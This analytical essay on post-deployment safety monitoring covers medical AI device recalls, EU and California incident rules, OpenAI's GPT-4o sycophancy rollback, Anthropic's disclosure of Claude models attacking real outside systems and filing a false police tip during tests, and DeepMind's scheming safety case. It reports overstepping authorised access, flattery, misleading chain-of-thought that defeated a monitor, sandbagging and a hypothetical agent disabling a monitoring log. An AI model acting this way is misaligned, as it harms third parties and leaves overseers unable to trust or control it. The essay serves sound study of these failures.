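An error that a clinician catches may go unreported. The patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury to report, and the doctor may not consider the error a malfunction. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it. A failing model therefore looks safer in MAUDE when doctors compensate well for its errors.

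Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports of significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, along with checks of its performance in different groups. This approach would suit planned changes better than unexpected ones. In the scanner example, the manufacturer might have nothing to report because only the hospital knew about the purchase.

The FDA's questions about change plans come closer to solving this. They cover how a manufacturer will track diagnostic errors that don't count as adverse events, changes in performance among subgroups, and adverse events after each update. Good answers would supply much of the information MAUDE lacks. But the questions are only suggested, and they concern only manufacturers that apply for a plan.

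In its guidance, the FDA does not give the number of devices that have an update plan, saying only that most applications with plans had been for devices that use machine learning. Researchers can count the plans themselves from the devices' public summaries, where the FDA recommends that each plan be described.

### Recalls

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, reports a similar recall rate of 5.8%, and adverse events for 5.2% of devices. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI, possibly because AI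 devices are safer or because their failures are harder to notice.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for each device. They found nothing for 826 devices, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, which accounted for about half of the recalls. The search may have missed some matches because product names differed, but a regulator who relied on these sources could have missed many of the problems.

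| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of those with one, but most of the gap disappears after adjusting for other differences. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Whether the device included hardware mattered much more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

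Of the 43 recalled products, 12 had problems with how people used the device, the most common type of problem. Retraining a model is unlikely to fix many of these. If hospitals connect unsupported scanners, for example, it may be better to make the software reject their images.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, so a loss of sensitivity matters even if nobody has been injured. Providers of medical devices can include this work in the monitoring that device law already requires.

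Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report one to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual limit is 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate incident duties.)

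For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental-rights laws, because device law already requires reports of physical harm. A detector that worked much worse for one ethnic group might therefore have to be reported as discrimination, which MAUDE has no category for. The scanner problem would probably not qualify unless it affected a protected group.

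None of this applies to AI in medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices in the group with the later date.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
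|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, but they apply only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines. In practice, they will presumably start on the same dates as the delayed Chapter III duties.

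### Should regulators approve changes in advance?

Advance approval lets device companies release planned updates sooner. Without it, they have the same incentive as carmakers to save up changes. A hospital with new scanners benefits little from a repair that is ready in March but waits months for authorisation. Advance approval also makes the company set its pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't quietly lower them for a model it has already paid to train.

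The main objection to planned updates is that the regulator approves the method for making them without seeing the results. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes made according to the plan, even when the company later submits a different application. The company largely decides whether a change fits the plan and whether the tests went well. If it is wrong, reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device incidents, are unlikely to reveal the mistake quickly.

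A plan also covers only what the company foresaw. Many of the most valuable field findings are surprises, such as a scanner that produces an unfamiliar kind of image, and the company has to handle these through the ordinary process. The FDA could accept broader plans, but it would then know less about what it was approving.

On balance, advance approval makes sense for narrow changes that a company can test on plenty of fresh data, such as adding support for a similar scanner. It would be easier to defend if the FDA required every plan to track performance separately for each hospital and software version. The law already lets the agency set performance requirements for planned changes and require notification if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

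The international forum of device regulators has also published guidance on change plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor it after release. A device that writes free text will be harder to fit into this scheme because its maker has to define what counts as an error before setting a pass mark or detecting drift.

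## Language-model incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Chatbot developers usually don't need a regulator's permission to update a model, and can change it for every user in about a day. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trouble detecting incidents in 2026. It had full transcripts of Claude's actions in tests, but in at least one case took about seven months to find a serious incident in them.

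### How users' ratings changed GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

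The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Waymo's school-bus fault also came from a combination of parts that had each seemed sound.

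An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone asking for flattery. A user wants an opinion on a plan to put all their savings into a weak business. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

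When the weight *w* is 0.3, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply scores 0.62. At 0.45, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin. The scores are equal at 0.375, and above that every round of training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights it used, so outsiders can't tell how much the update changed them.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but less with those who stay happy with bad advice for months.

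### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally gave good results. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. In V-model terms, OpenAI had this requirement on the left leg but no matching test on the right.

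OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that developers had just added to the training reward, so a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on them. If more people with harmful plans press thumbs-up because the model flatters them, the test records an improvement. Testing more users would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

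OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". None explicitly flagged sycophancy in this version, though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It uses expert testers to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results from those tests were a poor reason to overrule the testers. A vague feeling that something is off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little, but a few more days of testing could have made the concern more specific.

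### From release to rollback

| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Capture | Monitored early use and feedback for two days after completing the release on Friday 25 April |
| Triage | Decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the system prompt that night |
| Record | Published two accounts within about a week |
| Find the cause | Traced the fault, provisionally, to the combined training changes |
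| Revise | Began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours; planned changes to training |
| Verify | Started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process |
| Close | Announced new release rules, but no test result or threshold for closing the issue |

Field data therefore both contributed to the fault and helped to expose it. OpenAI trained the model to get more thumbs-ups, whatever users' reasons for giving them. After release, staff used feedback and usage data to decide whether the model's behaviour was acceptable, so a complaint could count as evidence against it. OpenAI doesn't say which signals persuaded it. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, staff had far more data than during the A/B test.

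The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it is quick, which made it a useful interim measure. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt to reduce the flattery, so some of those differences may have been part of the repair rather than the cause of the flattery.

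Going back to the old version worked because the model had changed, unlike at the hospital, where the scanners had changed. The old version was better than the new one, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, so nobody had shown that the old version met the requirement in the Model Spec.

### The new release rules

| Matter | In April 2025 | What OpenAI promised in May |
|---|---|---|
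| Deception and hallucination | Results mainly tracked progress | Either can block a release |
| Personality | Judged less formally than safety risks | Can block a release |
| Experts and A/B tests disagree | Positive user results prevailed | Concerns can block a release even when A/B tests look good |
| Sycophancy | No specific release evaluation | Evaluation becomes part of the process |
| Trials before release | Small A/B test | In some cases, also an "alpha" test for volunteers |
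| Announcement | None in advance for a "subtle" update | Announce every update, with known limitations |

These rules address the decision that went wrong. The company committed to letting proxy measurements or expert judgement block a release when it lacks a good metric, which is sensible for behaviour that is hard to quantify. But it published no thresholds, so staff under pressure to release could still reinterpret a bad result.

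OpenAI has since shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, which described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision resembles what the 2025 rules were meant to achieve, but the public record doesn't show that those rules caused it. OpenAI had seventeen months to change its procedures for other reasons, and a model that can act on a computer poses greater risks to a company than one that flatters users.

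### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and the company's own use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

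The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, reports that the false tip arrived on 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The 81 days between those dates include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and then to report it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

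Tesla missed crashes because its cars had not sent the data, whereas Anthropic had transcripts of its models' work but had difficulty searching them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic then widened the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked for incidents as severe as several it had already disclosed, found none, and then searched for less severe ones.

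That is a reasonable order for triage, since the worst incidents may need urgent action. But an outside organisation affected by a less serious incident has to wait, and it may have no other way to learn what happened. The police couldn't have known from the form that a language model had filled it in.

Anthropic judged that the actions had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had little impact partly because the police's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, caught it. Severity in a hazard log depends on the harm that could credibly follow from an event. If an officer had read the invented tip, it might have taken detectives away from a real case or cast suspicion on an innocent person. This near miss therefore deserved a higher severity rating than its outcome suggests.

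Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the four kinds of action occur, or compare their rates between versions of Claude.

Anthropic temporarily switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and intends to keep it off until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Like Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways, this protects outsiders whatever caused the behaviour. But it also limits evaluations in which Anthropic deliberately allows access to see how well Claude handles real tasks. The measure doesn't cover the company's everyday use of Claude or the training environments that have internet access, both of which it was still reviewing when it reported in October.

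Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this result shows only that the repair works on known failures, so Anthropic was right to wait for more evidence before restoring access.

### The earlier incidents and a corrected explanation

More serious events had prompted the search. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions stated that there was no internet connection, but the test environments, all built by the same outside partner, had one by mistake. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, published on 9 September 2026, corrects the company's July report in two ways.

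The first correction raised the number of incidents from three to four. In July, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The outside investigation therefore helped fill a gap in the record before reaching any conclusions.

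Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The search was very large, but finding four known incidents is weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. If a search has a probability *s* of catching any one incident, it catches all four with probability *s*⁴, which falls below 5% only when *s* is less than about 0.47. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only the possibility that the search misses more than about half of such incidents. Staff also knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than new ones.

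The second correction concerns the cause. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In September, the company wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

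To test the first explanation, researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts and altered the evidence. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped them. Clearer signs made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

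Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in the models and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the older explanation, that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it".

Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments would have prevented these incidents, and it has strengthened those environments. But isolation can't protect anyone when customers deliberately give Claude internet access. Anthropic considers behaviour like that in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and its released models have safeguards that these evaluations lacked. Even so, a log entry that listed only the test environments' open connection as the cause would have been closed too early.

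The investigators could not trace the biased reasoning to a single root cause in training. They found examples of it in reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning on a test the developers had kept out of training.

### Turning incidents into evaluations

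Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real. It has now built one from the incidents, along with tasks that a model can't complete without probing the boundary of its test environment. Some of these tasks draw on incidents at other companies.

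In the replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In the new evaluations, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, engaged in the tested behaviours about 30% of the time. This is a substantial improvement, though 30% is still high for an action that could damage somebody else's systems.

The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true in the replica, so they might behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing during the real incident, when it was false. Researchers therefore can't tell from the statement whether a model has recognized a simulation or would write the same thing in a real setting, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

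The company also used the three incidents from its July report to test its safeguards.

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards | Caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

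The last result is the most worrying. Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated and therefore find no real harm. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure because the same fault defeats both the system and its safeguard. A monitor that checks only actions would be less vulnerable.

Developers can also build evaluations from ordinary conversations, before anything has gone wrong. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described taking ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, having a newer model write the next reply, and checking that reply for misbehaviour. This method could have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information. Because the conversations come from real use, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

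The method would suit a fault like GPT-4o's, as long as someone knows to check for flattery. It suits Claude's actions on websites less well, because an old transcript can't show how a site would have responded to a different action. Developers would need to build a replica of the site, which the model might detect. Evaluations built from usage also cover only situations that have already occurred. Developers need to reserve some of the failures they find for testing, as the delivery-robot company did.

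### What serves as a hazard log

Neither company appears to publish a single register that follows each hazard from discovery to closure, though they may keep one internally. The public information is spread over several kinds of document, most of which describe a model or a period of time.

| What a hazard log holds | Nearest public equivalent |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour | OpenAI's Model Spec |
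| Hazards and risk ratings | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months |
| Incidents and causes | Separate reports, such as those on GPT-4o and Claude |
| Mitigations and test results | System cards, which the companies publish with major releases |
| Owner, status and closure of each hazard | No regular equivalent |

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to a hazard log. It starts from a way harm could occur, such as sabotage by a model, and supports its conclusion with separate claims about what earlier models did, what training rewards and what tests found. This structure is more like a safety case, which Google DeepMind has developed further. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) summarises evaluations and safeguards one model at a time, so readers have to compare summaries to follow a single hazard.

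Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in a later report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Willingness to raise a rating is a good sign, and the Nimrod team did not raise theirs after a duct burst. But one rating for such a broad risk gives little information about any particular hazard. A hazard log would record which incidents had raised the rating and what would have to change before it could be lowered.

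The same report described a gap that a hazard log might have exposed sooner. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's responses. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Checking that the filters existed would not have revealed the gap, but a hazard log also requires evidence that each mitigation works everywhere the hazard can arise, and names the person who must supply it.

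### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Two sets of rules now cover serious incidents with the most capable models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's duties are separate from those for high-risk systems in Articles 72 and 73 of the Act. California's SB 53, a state law, took effect in January 2026.

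| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
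| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Goes to | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | None required |

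SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts as an incident only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

GPT-4o's flattery would not have met that definition. The European code could have covered it if OpenAI had linked it to serious harm to somebody's mental health, but a general decline in the model's honesty would not be enough. The false tip in Philadelphia probably falls outside both. Claude's attacks on outside systems might count as serious cybersecurity breaches in Europe, but they don't seem to fit SB 53, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to evade oversight. Companies therefore don't have to report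 many of the events that are most useful for a hazard log.

Neither set of rules automatically requires a design revision after an incident, though the European code comes closer. It requires a company to analyse the root cause and tell the AI Office what it has done or plans to do. If a serious incident or near miss undermines the company's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, the company must update the model's safety report. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must reduce them, for example by retraining the model, adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

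Under SB 53, the company has to report the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to report a cause or a repair. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they respond to such incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to revise its models after an incident would have to do so, but each company decides whether to make that promise.

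Both sets of deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so neither limits how long the company can take to find it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August, so even a two-day deadline would have started only in August.

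## Google DeepMind's safety case and methods for keeping such cases current

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its goals were bad. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, note that this avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good. DeepMind first argues that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances well enough to exploit them) and the ability to evade oversight as stealthily as the most skilled humans. It then uses test tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

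### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

They used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so its good opinion of the method isn't independent. In Assurance 2.0, a safety case is a tree of claims, with an explicit argument connecting each claim to the claims or evidence below it. Reviewers search the tree for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Someone must assess and accept the risk from any minor doubts that are left.

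Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody just adopted a colleague's opinion. Two of them then took a branch each, checked every step and criticised each other's work. The team weighed the test results by asking whether they were more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. Finally, it wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case, to try to show that the model was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter a developer's bias towards its own conclusion, but it produces a long list of faults.

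They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the underlying abilities in real use. Industries that face comparable harm often require a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

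The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is strong. It shows that one change, accepted through normal channels, can do severe damage before anyone stops it. Because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur could have escaped detection.

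### What the case covers, and for how long

DeepMind's main claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y". The reviewers could not establish exactly what several of its terms meant.

| Term | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| AI model | Whether it includes tools, long-term memory and the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal deployment | Whether it means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
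| Severe harm | The threshold; they assumed $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties |

Depending on how the wording is read, the evidence could be adequate or useless. A model that drafts text for a small research team has few ways to cause a billion dollars of damage, but the same model with permission to change Android's code has many more. The wording also covers any severe harm, while the case is mostly about scheming. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it included harm from honest mistakes, or from a scheming model combined with a malicious employee.

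DeepMind limited the case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Counted from publication, that period ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared. Even a team that started on the day of publication and worked at the same pace would have finished with only a month of that period left.

A time limit is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind is trying to improve many of the abilities that the model lacks, according to its safety case. Situational awareness helps an agent finish useful tasks, and stealth draws on creativity and planning, which customers also want. Successful product development could therefore invalidate the case before the four months are over. The reviewers want DeepMind to state in advance which observed behaviours would invalidate it.

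### Missing records and three demands

In other safety-critical industries, a safety case comes with engineering records that a reviewer can check. DeepMind published three threat models, in which an AI sabotages code, research or the company's decisions. The reviewers considered them a useful start, but found no hazard log listing the causes, consequences and severity of each hazard. They also found no numerical risk targets, no table linking safety requirements to tests, and no assessment of the remaining risk. DeepMind may have some of these records internally.

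Without a risk target, it is hard to say how good a test result has to be. The review quotes DeepMind describing its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". This is a fair admission for a new kind of test, but passing such a threshold can't be converted into a level of risk.

The reviewers say any AI safety case must meet three requirements to remain valid during operation. The examples in the last column are invented.

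| Demand | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers for re-evaluation | Events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or news of a threat | The company lets the model change live code |
| Feedback of operational data | A process for taking strange behaviour, near misses and shifts in test scores into the hazard log and the estimate of remaining risk | An agent switches off a monitoring log while repairing a fault; staff reopen the entry for loss of oversight |
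| Limits of validity | The model version, deployment and capability levels beyond which the case no longer holds | The case covers one version, used by one team, while it solves fewer than a fifth of the stealth tasks |

Each demand depends on the others. If nobody connects the disabled log to the hazard log, engineers will probably treat it as an ordinary bug. If someone does connect them but the safety case has no stated limits, staff can argue indefinitely over whether the case still holds.

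A commitment that appears to come from DeepMind's own safety framework is much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it as "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", referring to safety cases. A company could meet this commitment without ever changing a safety case. The paper praises the commitment but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

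### Research or a basis for deployment

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or published it as research. The model card, a public summary of the model and its tests, cites the case. But the September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* describes DeepMind's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. The gaps they found are serious if managers relied on the case to deploy the model. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing hazard log is unsurprising, and the review mainly lists what to add before anyone relies on such an argument. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and tests that made their review possible.

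DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a later model, has sections on monitoring after launch, independent external testing and deliberate underperformance in tests. The reviewers had criticised the 2025 case for failing to rule out deliberate underperformance.

Researchers disagree about how well safety cases suit AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether they are the right approach for a technology that changes so fast. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) supports their use but recommends that developers consider risk throughout a system's life. Doing so requires a practical way to revise the cases.

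### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed revising a safety case as operating data come in. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* presents this work as a cycle of four activities. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor relevant data, analyse the data to update their confidence, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

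Keeping a safety case current goes against the traditional view, described in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating after the system enters service. An engineer who accepts that view has a reason to avoid updating the argument, because an update looks like admitting a mistake.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, apply the idea to *practical drift*, in which staff relax one safeguard after another to get more out of a system. Because no accident follows, they don't notice that the risk has risen above the level a regulator approved. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit. The Nimrod's crews and maintainers similarly became used to fuel leaks.

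Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to find the centreline. If the markings are obscured, a safeguard should disengage the network. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. After the aircraft enters service, the operator lets it stray further before the safeguard disengages the network, which gets aircraft off the runway sooner. In the next ten taxi operations, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition, since a looser one would hide the effect of the change.

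Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. They also raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%, then recalculate the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

| | Approved baseline | Network disengaged later | Emergency braking also delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |
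| Compared with baseline | 1 | 1.5 times | 15 times |
| Result | Low risk | Low risk | Above the permitted risk |

The first change raises the risk by half but leaves it in the Low category. A hazard log that recorded only the category would show no change, so someone could approve the second relaxation believing that the first had not increased the risk. Tracking the ratio of the risk to its baseline would reveal the trend in time to stop it, without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway.

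The warning isn't very reliable with so little data. If the safeguard still worked 75% of the time, it would fail four or more times in ten about 22% of the time. Denney and Pai's indicator allows two failures in ten, and an unchanged safeguard would exceed that about 47% of the time.

The example also counts exposure inconsistently. It treats the other six operations as successes for the safeguard, but assumes that the markings were obscured only four times. If the markings were clear in those six operations, the aircraft didn't need the safeguard then, and it failed every time it was needed. If they were obscured all ten times, the estimate of how often markings are obscured is too low. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real operator could make the same mistake by counting every uneventful trip as evidence that a safeguard works.

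### Deciding what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan (2023) would use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas companies often monitor whatever data they already have. For each claim in the case, engineers would ask what could happen in operation to challenge it, then monitor for that event. DeepMind's case, for example, relies on human oversight, so DeepMind would need to count the changes that went live without a proper review. Incident reports alone would probably miss these changes because they might cause no visible trouble.

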